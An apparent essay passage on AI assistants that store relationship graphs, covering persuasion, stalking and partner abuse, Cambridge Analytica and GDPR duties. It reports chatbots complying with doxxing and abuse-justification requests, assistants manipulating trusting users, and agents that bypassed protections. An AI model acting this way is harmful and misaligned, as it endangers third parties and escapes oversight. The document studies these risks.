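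The researchers inferred closeness from how often each pair of friends interacted on Facebook, and treated roughly the most active fifth of pairs as close. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment on Facebook users, run in 2012. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), the abstract of a talk on both elections, also describes strong ties as instrumental in getting people to vote.

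These experiments were about turnout, and reminding people to do something they already approve of is easier than changing their minds. Facebook's record of who was close to whom was enough for the message to work, and Bond and colleagues did not test whether a more detailed record would have made it work better.

### Four uses of a relationship graph

A persuader with a relationship graph could use it to choose who delivers the message. Suppose a campaign wants Joan to oppose a new housing development. The Facebook result suggests asking one of her ten or so close friends to forward its leaflet, rather than one of the hundred others. If the campaign chose by counting messages, it might pick Owen, because he and Joan wrote to each other constantly until they separated. Her relationship graph records the separation and the dispute over the deposit, so a campaign with access to it would ask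 Ruth instead.

The persuader could also tell Joan that her friend Ruth has already signed the petition, without involving Ruth. This is close to what Facebook did with its row of faces, except that Facebook showed friends who had actually clicked. If Ruth hasn't signed, Joan could discover the lie by calling her.

Timing is a third use. A company selling holidays for single travellers could write to Joan on the evening after a quarrel with Ruth. No experiment has tested messages timed to a quarrel, but Velez and colleagues found that the hidden campaign's effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it. They warn that these groups were not random, but the pattern suggests that persuasion works best shortly before the decision.

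Finally, a persuader could learn what works on Joan by trying things and recording the results, as Muse does in its notes on nudges. *MERIT* (2026) is a persuasion system that stores the person's history and why earlier approaches worked. It beat another memory system at advancing its goal in 51 of 75 comparisons. However, the comparisons used invented personas, who may be more predictable than real people.

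One user provides very little data for this kind of learning. If Joan acts on 10% of nudges with one wording and 15% with another, an assistant would need about 680 attempts with each to distinguish them reliably. At two nudges a day, that would take almost two years. Detecting a difference between 20% and 60% would take about 20 attempts with each, or under three weeks. Muse's note that a user responds better late in the evening could be right if the effect is large, but many notes about smaller effects would be noise. A provider could detect smaller effects by combining results from many users.

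### Outsiders, advertisers and the assistant itself

The methods available depend on who is persuading. An outsider with a stolen copy of the graph can choose a messenger or mention a friend, but the copy soon goes out of date and doesn't record how Joan reacted. The outsider may also be able to send her only one message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

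An advertiser could benefit from the graph without seeing it by paying the company that keeps it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared ways of promoting sponsored products. About 22% of people chose a sponsored product after using an ordinary search page, 27% did when a chatbot only listed sponsored products first, and 61.2% did when the chatbot actively tried to persuade them.

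Telling people about the promotion hardly helped. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% still chose a sponsored product. The alerts in the manipulation experiment worked far better, perhaps because they identified a specific tactic as the agent used it, while people learn from a label only that someone has paid. Chatbots instructed to hide their intent persuaded fewer people (40.7%). This result and the hidden political campaign both suggest that a persuader loses some influence by being discreet, though 40.7% is still almost twice the rate for the search page.

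The assistant itself has the most opportunities to persuade Joan, whether it follows a company's instructions or an aim it acquired by accident in training. It sees how she responds, can bring up a subject at any time, and can earn her trust by being useful. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants first gave either good or bad help, then argued for wrong answers. When participants had received feedback on their answers, assistants that had given good help won agreement 67% of the time and moved people's confidence about 36 percentage points further than those that had given bad help. Without feedback, having given good help made no difference.

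Joan gets feedback of this kind whenever her assistant correctly remembers Ruth's allergy or a friend's birthday. She might then trust its opinion of Ruth too much, because an assistant that remembers facts well can still judge people badly.

### The case for doubt

There are good reasons to think knowing someone's relationships would add little. Models persuade mostly by supplying facts about the issue, and knowing that Ruth is Joan's sister adds no facts about housing or taxation. In the contest with the debaters, the AI lost its lead when it could no longer write more than they did, which suggests it hadn't been winning through insight into people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) raises the possibility that models persuade with general rules of thumb, without working out why a person thinks as they do. Such a model might not make good use of a relationship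 graph.

The largest study also suggests that relationship data would add little persuasive power. Giving its models people's own reasons for their opinions increased persuasion by less than half a point out of 100, and a friend's name seems less useful than those reasons for changing someone's politics.

The Facebook experiment also doesn't show that a machine can influence people as a friend does by mentioning that friend. The friends in the experiment had really clicked the button, many of them probably saw each other in person, and Bond and colleagues think unobserved conversations may account for some of the effect. An assistant that mentions Ruth can't reproduce a conversation with her, and Joan may find it intrusive if the assistant mentions Ruth too often.

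Above all, direct evidence is missing on how humans respond to persuasive messages about their real friends. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) comes closest, because it gives AI persuaders a list of their social connections, but their targets are also AI models.

This case is convincing for politics but weaker for decisions about the relationships themselves. If Joan is wondering whether to lend Ruth more money, facts about Ruth are directly relevant, and an assistant that has them can choose which to mention. The study of share rankings suggests that arguments tailored to a person can have a substantial effect when that person's circumstances bear on the choice and no answer is clearly right, as in most decisions about family and friends.

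### A trial that would settle it

*AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* (2026), a trial under way that was registered by a researcher at University College London, may answer part of the question. It will study how a chatbot's memory affects its users' beliefs and is due to end in September 2027. To find out what knowledge of relationships contributes, researchers would have to test it separately from everything else an assistant remembers.

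Researchers could recruit people who already use a connected assistant and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group's assistant would know nothing about the user, the second's would have 40 facts about the user alone, and the third's would have 20 facts about the user and 20 about the user's relationships. Because the second and third groups' assistants would have the same number of facts, any difference between them would come from the kind of knowledge, not the amount. All three assistants would need the same aim, evidence and length limit.

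The assistant should try to persuade people to do something harmless and easy to check, such as booking an eye test. A second version should concern a relationship, such as getting back in touch with an old friend, since personal knowledge may matter more there. The researchers should record what participants do over several weeks, as well as what they say they believe. They should also ask participants whether they felt pushed, and have independent readers judge whether the assistant's methods were fair.

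The trial would have to be large. For an even chance of assignment to either of two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)²

where *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of people's changes of opinion. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the manipulation experiment, *s* was 25 points for people who had no alerts. With that value, detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 2,450 people per group, and detecting one of 0.43 points would take about 53,000. A trial the size of the eight-week experiment could therefore find a moderate effect of relationships but would miss a very small one.

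Contacts would have to agree as well, because the assistant would be using facts about them to influence somebody they know. Asking all 300 people in Joan's graph would be impractical, so the researchers could limit the assistant to facts about her five closest friends and relatives, the kind of people through whom the Facebook message spread.

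## Users who turn an assistant against people they know

An assistant is supposed to help whoever is logged in, which can endanger the people that user asks about. For example, a user may want to know what her former partner is doing when he doesn't want her to know, and her question may look like any other she asks that day.

### Why closeness defeats ordinary security

In *Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) call such dangers intimate threats. The term covers threats between family members, couples, close friends, and carers and the people they look after. Levy and Schneier argue that many security measures depend on assumptions that don't hold between people who are close. A secret question about a first pet keeps out strangers, but a husband probably knows the answer. A screen lock is little use against somebody who has watched the owner unlock the phone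 every day for years. A partner can also demand the password, and refusing may be dangerous.

Levy and Schneier add that the attacker often has authority over the victim. This authority may come from the law, as it does for parents and people with a power of attorney, or from a system's design. Asking for consent then doesn't protect the victim, because the person who consents on the victim's behalf is also the attacker. The design of relationship graphs gives users this kind of authority, because Joan's consent also covers what her accounts contain about Owen.

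Rosanna Bellini, who studies abusive partners, points out that designers of anti-phishing and fraud-prevention tools mostly think of criminals who want money, and can overlook people who want control. A thief usually gives up when a theft stops being worth the effort, but a former partner may carry on for years with nothing to gain.

An assistant also removes a protection that people used to have after a separation, when each partner's knowledge of the other gradually went out of date as they moved house, changed jobs and made new friends. If Joan's accounts stay connected to her assistant and mutual friends keep writing to her, its page on Owen could stay current for years without her asking about him.

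### The low skill that abuse requires

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) is a qualitative study, with 89 participants, of how abusive partners use technology to threaten, monitor, impersonate and harass their victims. Many of the attacks in the study were technically unsophisticated. The attacker was often a "UI-bound adversary", someone who gets into the victim's device or account and uses the same screens and buttons as the victim. Others installed a ready-made spying app. The study was not designed to measure how common each practice is.

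This finding matters for assistants because misusing one takes even less skill. An abuser could use a single sentence to ask for signs of a new relationship, without knowing where to find them.

### Asking one's own assistant

No published test has measured how often an assistant helps its user pursue someone described in a relationship graph, but journalists have tested whether chatbots supply strangers' addresses from the web. In December 2025, Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* the results of giving Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 private individuals. Grok returned a correct, current home address for 10 of them, an old address for seven and a correct work address for four. In a dozen cases it gave somebody else's details, which could send a pursuer to the wrong person's home.

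Grok flatly refused only once, a rate of 3%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, though Dupré does not say how many she tried. Grok also often volunteered phone numbers and lists of relatives with their addresses, assembling a small relationship graph from public sources. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis of the test written for the privacy group EPIC, connects the problem to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details.

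*Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* describes a second test, in which Dupré asked directly for help with stalking. Grok complied, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined and encouraged the user to seek mental health care. The article gives no refusal rates, so it shows a large difference between products but not how reliably the other four refuse.

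These refusals may not carry over to a user's own contacts. A request for a stranger's home address is unusual enough to seem suspicious, but people often ask for a friend's address to send a parcel. Joan's assistant would have little reason to refuse if she asked for an address from her own mailbox.

Models can also be more lenient when a request concerns a partner. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) sent each of six systems 1,600 requests on 21 December 2025. Each request asked for a message justifying a form of digital abuse, such as tracking someone, threatening them or sharing their intimate images. The researchers varied the victim's relationship to the user, what the victim had consented to and how strongly the victim had objected.

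| System | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |

ChatGPT complied with 15.3% of requests about a spouse or live-in partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger. Claude complied with 9.4% and 0.3%, respectively. Most of Claude's failures involved tracking and monitoring, where it complied with 9.25% of requests.

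To isolate the effect of the relationship, the researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests that were identical except for a label such as "my wife" or "a stranger". The partner label made ChatGPT 4.4 times as likely to comply and Claude 10.8 times as likely. They chose more pairs from the kinds of request that had already got past a system, so these multiples don't measure how often the systems fail in ordinary use. The researchers also counted an answer as compliance if it gave a warning and then supplied the message. Without such answers, Claude's overall failure rate falls from 3.4% to 0.7%.

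The requests were for excuses, which is different from asking where somebody is. The systems also had no stored information about the user, and their makers have since released newer models. But the result suggests a risk for relationship graphs, because a graph could add the label "partner" to a request even if the user never typed it, and that label made these models less careful. A graph that also recorded a separation or a request for no contact could make a model more careful, if the model's designers had trained it to consider such facts.

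### Opening someone else's assistant

An abuser can also use the victim's assistant, on a shared computer or a phone taken by force. One consequence reported in Chen and colleagues' review is the exposure of stored data to other people who use the same assistant. The assistant can't easily tell who is typing. If Joan lived with a controlling partner who picked up her unlocked phone, the assistant would answer him as if he were Joan.

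Besides Joan's movements, he would learn from her graph whom she trusts, which friends know about the trouble at home and who might offer her a spare room. Coercive control, the pattern of domination that researchers find in many abusive relationships, commonly involves isolating the victim, and the graph would show him whom to drive away first. He could also use Farah's illness or Ruth's debt to pressure them.

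No public case seems to document an abuser reading a victim's relationship graph in this way. Consumer assistants have kept such detailed records for only a short time, and the abuse would be hard to notice because it leaves little evidence beyond a few extra questions in the chat history. Freed and colleagues' findings still make such abuse likely, because their participants described abusers using ordinary devices through their normal interfaces, and this attack requires nothing more.

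### Fixations that reached the courts

In other cases, the assistant may have encouraged a user's fixation on someone. The case with the clearest outcome is the prosecution of Brett Dadig, a podcaster from near Pittsburgh. In *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania announced on 2 December that it had charged him with 14 counts involving 11 women in several states. He had turned up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, published their names and locations, and threatened violence.

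Prosecutors wrote that Dadig relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms. Court Watch reported that, according to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters". Ward makes clear in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that the claim of encouragement comes from Dadig himself. Because he is accused of stalking, he has an obvious reason to shift some of the blame, so the indictment is better evidence that he consulted ChatGPT than that ChatGPT caused what he did.

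Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026, according to the same office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", as WPXI reported in *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

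*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in California in April 2026. An anonymous woman claims that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. He allegedly sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. As a former partner, he would have known many of these people already, but someone who knew her less well could have found them in a relationship graph.

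The woman also claims that OpenAI received at least three warnings about her ex-partner. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports her allegation that the company's safety system blocked his account and an employee restored it. No court has confirmed these claims.

Another lawsuit concerns a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself. It claims that ChatGPT radicalised him against her over months of conversation (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The plaintiffs say that she never used ChatGPT and could not protect herself "from a danger she could not see". People whom users discuss with an assistant generally cannot see what is said about them or protect themselves from it. If the assistant also stored the user's suspicions as facts, it could repeat them in later conversations and seem to confirm them.

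凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, says that in March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Florida man, began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He described the woman's interests and the places she often went, and then threatened to kill her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. By then he had also threatened her family. Police arrested him that month.

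Zhou pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation under an agreement that spared him prison and a felony conviction on his record. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that he must also wear an electronic tag for two years. The file that police received contained none of ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show whether the assistant discouraged him, encouraged him or did neither.

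None of these four cases is reported to have involved a stored relationship graph. Zhou's comes closest because he typed in the kind of facts that a person page would hold, but it is unclear from the accounts whether ChatGPT saved them to memory.

### One question, three purposes

Suppose Joan and Owen also have a young son, who splits each week between them. Joan asks her assistant when Owen is usually free. It could tell her that he is busy on Thursday evenings because he plays football.

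Joan may want to arrange a handover. She may want to turn up where Owen is after he has asked her to leave him alone. Or she may be afraid of him and want to collect her belongings while he is out. She could word her request the same way in all three cases. Answering could endanger Owen in the second case, while refusing would inconvenience Joan in the first and could endanger her in the third.

Joan's later requests might make her purpose clearer than a single question does. To arrange a handover, she would settle on a time, write to Owen and stop asking. If she were pursuing him, she might keep asking after the practical matters were settled, move on to whom he was seeing and what he had told her sister, and never send him a message he could answer. But a frightened person may also ask about someone repeatedly without writing to him, so the pattern can still mislead.

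An assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by offering to ask Owen which evenings suit him. That would work well if Joan wanted to arrange a handover, but it would be of little use if she were pursuing him, because Owen would know about the question and decide what to say. If Joan said she was afraid of him, the assistant should not contact him, but it could help her make arrangements through a solicitor or a domestic abuse service. Even if she were lying, this help would not reveal where Owen was.

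### Storing and compiling less

An assistant could leave some facts about contacts out of its memory, such as a former partner's address and weekly routine. This would also limit what someone could learn from a seized phone. But Joan may need Owen's address for a legal letter about the deposit on their old flat. The address would still be in her mailbox, on the removal firm's invoice, so the rule would have to cover what the assistant looks up as well as what it stores.

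A more selective rule could depend on the relationships recorded in the graph. When Joan's assistant records that she and Owen have separated, it could stop adding facts about where he lives, whom he sees and how he spends his week, but keep what they still have to settle, such as the deposit and their son's timetable. Former couples who get on well might find this irritating. A determined user could get around the rule by telling the assistant that Owen was just a friend, but it would still stop the assistant from tracking him by default.

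Providers could also limit compiled profiles. An assistant might answer a specific question about Owen but decline to gather everything it can find about him into one document. Muse, by contrast, compiles information about people into pages. The limit would hinder users with good reasons to compile information, such as someone preparing evidence for court.

Adding an instruction to the model may be the easiest measure. When Lyu and colleagues added a short preamble saying that the request was being evaluated under a European Union directive on violence against women, all six systems refused almost every request, including the four that had refused almost none without it. When a system was told afterwards that its answer was harmful, it agreed, but in new conversations a week later, ChatGPT again complied with 98.6% of the requests it had failed to refuse before, and Claude with all of them.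 The study tested only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how often the preamble would also block a victim asking for help.

### Watching for patterns

An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations can't detect that a user has asked about the same person forty times, but one with memory could. Zhou's case shows how much a provider can sometimes learn from a series of conversations. According to 박, OpenAI has a specialist team review conversations that suggest a plan to seriously harm someone, and may inform the police if the team finds an imminent threat.

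Most pursuit is less explicit than a threat to kill, which makes it much harder to detect. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 1 million users are using its assistant to pursue someone. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else:

- It correctly flags 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 people.
- It wrongly flags 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995 people.

Only about one in seven of the flagged users would be pursuing anyone. These figures are invented, but the same problem would arise with a classifier of gay men in the MIT data. To find the 800, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of nearly 5,000 innocent people. Those conversations would also contain other people's secrets, so a false alarm about Joan could expose Farah's diagnosis to a stranger at the provider.

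Mistakenly reporting an innocent person to the police can do them serious harm, far more than refusing to answer one more question about Owen. An assistant could therefore respond to a worrying pattern by declining to give his whereabouts, and involve human reviewers only if there were signs of violence. Software on the user's own machine could decide whether to decline, without sending the conversation to anyone.

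If Joan used an encrypted assistant such as the planned Muse Confidential VM, and only she held the key, Meta's staff could not read her conversations to look for stalking. The encryption that protects Owen's page from thieves would also hide how Joan used the page. Any check for stalking would have to run inside the encrypted machine.

### Locking an abuser out

Victims may need to remove an abuser from their own assistant, or to stop the abuser from using another assistant against them. In the California lawsuit, the court acted within days. A judge ordered OpenAI on 13 April to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Getting the order took a lawyer, a lawsuit and an emergency hearing, which many victims could not arrange quickly, if at all.

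A provider could accept requests directly from victims, but it would have to guard against false ones. An abuser might use a fast procedure to cut his partner off from the assistant she was using to plan her escape. Briefly suspending an account while someone checks the facts would limit the damage from a wrong decision, but it would not retrieve pages the user had already exported or stop the user from connecting the same mailbox to a different assistant.

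To secure her own assistant, Joan would need a quick way to end every other session, disconnect devices and change how she signs in. Questions about her past would be a poor way to confirm her identity, since a former partner could answer them, and a code sent to a shared phone would be no better.

*Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' experiences into phases of physical control, escape and life apart. Locking an abuser out completely is most useful during and after the escape. While he still has physical control, a sudden password change could anger him or reveal that the victim is preparing to leave. She may be safer if the assistant lets her delete a conversation without leaving an obvious gap, though an abuser could use the same feature to hide what he had asked.

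### Victims as users

Assistants can also help victims. In *Is my phone hacked?*, a field study of computer-security help for survivors, Freed, Havron and colleagues cite earlier findings that victims have few sources of help when a partner uses technology against them. An assistant is available at any hour, and victims can ask it whether a partner's behaviour is normal before they feel ready to tell a person. Its advice could be wrong, so it should also direct them to people trained to help.

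It could also help her keep a record. The woman Zhou threatened had saved many screenshots of his messages, and police arrested him after obtaining those and his conversations with ChatGPT. A connected assistant could list such messages by date and find the ones that arrived after she asked him to stop. This work is laborious, and rereading the messages can be distressing. She would also need to keep the originals, because an assistant's summary might contain errors that the other side could use to discredit her.

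A limit on compiled profiles could mistakenly block Joan's record of abuse, because it would be a long file about one person. The provider could distinguish between what a contact has done to the user and what the contact does elsewhere. Joan's record would consist mainly of messages Owen had sent her and times he had come to her door, while a file for pursuing him would contain mainly his address, his timetable and the people he was with when she was not there. The distinction is imperfect, since a victim may also need to know that her abuser has moved to the next street, but it would let an assistant help with most of the abuse record without compiling a file for pursuit.

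## People who never agreed: from Facebook friends' data to Muse

Joan's assistant needs only her permission to start a page on Owen. Similarly, Facebook once let outside apps collect data about a user's friends with only that user's consent.

### One quiz and 87 million people

In the early 2010s, a Facebook app could ask the people who installed it for data about their friends as well as themselves. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this permission in a personality quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people installed it. Facebook later estimated that the app might have collected data on up to 87 million people, about 290 for each person who installed it.

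For most friends, the data consisted of a public profile, a birthday, a current city and the pages they had liked. A small number of quiz-takers also let the app read their private messages, including those from friends. Joan gives the same kind of access when she connects her messages to an assistant.

The friends could have refused, but few would have known how. The setting that controlled which of their details other people's apps could take was separate from Facebook's main privacy settings, and it allowed sharing by default. Someone who had restricted their posts to friends might reasonably have assumed that no app could read them.

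Kogan's company passed data on Americans to SCL, the group behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The figure of 87 million is Facebook's upper estimate of how many people's data the app collected, not the number of files that reached the consultancy.

Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this access to friends' data and gave existing apps a year to adapt. The penalties came after the story became widely known in 2018. That October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for breaking an earlier privacy order, and Facebook accepted a stricter one.

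None of this gave people control of the data that had already left Facebook. David Carroll, an American academic, used UK law to ask Cambridge Analytica for everything it held about him, and received only part of it. The ICO ordered the company's affiliate SCL Elections to answer him properly. SCL didn't comply, and a court fined it £15,000 in January 2019. Carroll didn't get his full file, even though he knew whom to ask and had the regulator's support.

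### What Cambridge Analytica did with the data

Cambridge Analytica advertised that it held more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. In October 2020 Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament on what her staff had found in about 700 terabytes of evidence. She thought the claim might have been exaggerated. The company had combined Kogan's data with large amounts of commercially available voter data and analysed it mostly with standard methods and off-the-shelf software.

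The company's models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them. Denham concluded that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public. Denham also found that the company had taken no part in the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership beyond some early enquiries.

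Denham's letter removes most of the reason to believe that the company had an unusually powerful technique, and it fits the later trials in which personal data added little to political persuasion. It can't prove that the company's advertising changed no votes, because she did not measure that. The friends had grounds to object even if the adverts persuaded nobody, because a stranger had obtained their details through a quiz they never took.

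### How the risk grows with other people's choices

The quiz exposed so many people because each of them needed only one friend to install it. The same arithmetic applies to connected assistants. Suppose Farah has *k* acquaintances. Each uses an assistant that keeps a page on her with probability *p*, and an attacker compromises each such account with probability *q*. Any one acquaintance exposes her with probability *pq*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *pq*)ᵏ. Therefore:

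chance of appearing in at least one compromised graph = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ᵏ

With 150 acquaintances, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%. These values are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result depends on them. Nobody has published a reliable figure for *q*.

| Acquaintances who use such an assistant | 1 account in 1,000 compromised | 1 account in 100 compromised |
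|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 36% |
| 60% | 8.6% | 59% |

The formula doesn't include Farah's own precautions. Even if she uses strong passwords and avoids AI assistants altogether, her risk will rise as her friends start using them.

A person can appear in a stolen graph without having a secret exposed, though. Most of the 150 would hold little about Farah beyond a birthday and a job. If only five friends know about the lymphoma, the chance that a thief learns of it this way is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

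The formula also makes the crude assumption that accounts are compromised independently. Friends tend to choose the same products, and one flaw can expose many accounts at once. At the other extreme, suppose there is a 1% chance that a single break-in exposes every account. Farah's chance of exposure then falls to about 1%, but the thief would get about 15 graphs that mention her, along with everybody else's. The average number of stolen graphs that include her, *kpq*, is 0.15 in both cases. Keeping each user's data on a separate machine, as Meta does with Muse, mainly guards against the rarer, larger break-in that exposes every account.

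### Whether European law covers Joan

The main European law on such records is the GDPR, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The law covers almost any handling of personal data by computer, but it exempts a person engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". Without that exemption, Joan would need a legal justification for keeping her address book.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made a web page about her fellow volunteers and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. In 2003 the Court held that the exemption didn't cover her, because anyone on the internet could read the page. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, responded to attacks on his house by putting up a camera that also filmed the street and the house opposite. In 2014 the Court held that filming a public space was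 not purely personal, although he might still have a legitimate reason to do it.

A 2018 ruling on Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland concerned the records most like a relationship graph. Members who preached from door to door kept notes on the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances, to help them remember for the next visit. Those people did not know about the notes and had not agreed to them. The Court held that the preaching extended beyond the members' private lives, so the exemption did not apply.

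Joan is probably exempt when she uses her assistant to remember birthdays and plan dinners, but she would probably lose the exemption if she published her page on Owen. The exemption is less certain for her page on Graham, because he is her manager and the facts come from her work email.

### Why it may cover the provider anyway

An exemption for Joan does not extend to the company that runs her assistant. The GDPR's preamble states that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household activities.

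The law gives most duties to the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. A provider that only stored Joan's notes for her would be a processor, with fewer duties, but Meta has a weak claim to that role. Joan chose to connect her accounts, while Meta wrote the instruction to keep a page on everyone and the headings for each page. In the Finnish case, the Court treated the religious community as a controller along with its members because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it had no access to their notes. The Court has not yet ruled on an assistant's pages, so this is an argument by analogy.

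A controller needs a lawful basis for using each person's data. Joan can consent only for herself, and her contract with Meta can't be the basis for using Farah's data, because Farah isn't a party to it. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires a real purpose, data that is necessary for it, and a fair balance with the rights of the person concerned. Reading Farah's message to find out when she is free for dinner would probably meet these conditions. Updating a page about her conflicts and family every hour would be much harder to justify, because an assistant can arrange dinner without it.

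Health data is a bigger obstacle. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other matters unless a specific exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The volunteer's injured foot counted as health data in Lindqvist's case, and Farah's lymphoma certainly does too. In 2022 the Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner can fall under this ban, because it may reveal the person's sexual orientation. A line marked "partner of" in a relationship graph can reveal the same thing.

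On a strict reading, then, a provider may not record Farah's diagnosis without asking her. The objection is that an email company already stores the message in which she told Joan, and nobody expects the company to ask Farah first. But the company keeps the message as Farah wrote it and delivers it to the person she chose, without extracting the diagnosis and filing it under her name.

### Notice, and the WhatsApp precedent

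Under the GDPR, a company that gets data about someone from another person must normally tell the person the data describes, within a month, what it holds, why, and where it came from. The company need not contact each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, such as by giving this information in a public notice.

The best precedent on this duty is a 2021 decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission against WhatsApp. When a user turned on a feature for finding contacts, WhatsApp copied the phone numbers in the user's address book, including those of people who had never joined. It converted each non-user's number into a shortened code, deleted the number, and kept the code so it could tell users when a contact signed up. WhatsApp argued that it handled the numbers on its users' behalf and that the codes were not personal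 data.

The Irish regulator decided that WhatsApp was itself a controller. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, decided that the codes made from phone numbers were personal data. WhatsApp had therefore failed to give non-users the notice they were due. The €225 million fine also covered failures towards users, and WhatsApp has challenged the decision in court. A page with a name and a diagnosis is much more clearly personal data than a code made from a phone number.

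Companies have tended to meet this duty with a public notice. In a 2024 version of its notice for non-users, Meta explained that it copied names, phone numbers and email addresses daily from the address books of users who allowed it. Farah could learn from such a notice that somebody may have uploaded her number, but not who. She could learn from a similar notice for Muse that pages on contacts exist, but not that one of them is about her.

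### Access, correction, erasure and objection

If a contact such as Farah does find out, she can ask the controller for a copy of her data, have errors corrected, ask for erasure, and object to any use that relies on legitimate interests. If she objects, the controller must stop that use unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

These rights cover opinions about a person as well as the facts on a page. In 2017 the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an assistant's view that Ruth avoids talking about money is Ruth's data. It is also Joan's data, because it describes her relationship with her sister. The law limits the right of access where it would harm someone else's rights, so Meta could withhold the parts of the page that would reveal what Joan said in confidence.

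An assistant's memory sits in files outside the model, so such requests are technically easier to meet than requests about training data. Loomba and Leong point out that a law may treat those files like any other database of personal information. They also note that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date. A page that still listed Owen as Joan's partner a year after they separated would not meet that requirement.

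### How regulators met Muse

Regulators had little time to prepare. In a January 2026 report, the ICO still considered many uses of AI agents unproven or in development. By October it was asking Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about agents already in tests or on the market. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) reported that some agents had bypassed protections or used unauthorised channels. The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence, and its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, warned that autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". By then, ten developers, including Meta, had made or promised changes such as clearer information and better ways for people to use their rights.

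Meta then launched Muse in the UK. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out the regulator's main expectations for consumer agents. Companies should build in privacy from the start, and whoever develops or deploys an agent must make sure it complies fully with the law. Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes Farah, so the regulator has accepted in principle that Joan's settings are not enough.

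Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, which lets the ICO examine the technology, the experience of using it and the feedback. The ICO keeps its ordinary powers and did not declare that Muse complies. But the statement sets no deadline and does not explain how someone without an account would have any control. Feedback is also a poor way to learn about harm to contacts, because they can't complain about a page they don't know exists.

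Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for Meta in the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, says that people who write to someone with a connected agent "are likely to have no knowledge" that the agent may read their messages. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents. They promised not to after the regulator told them that this would break the GDPR. The regulator did not name the companies.

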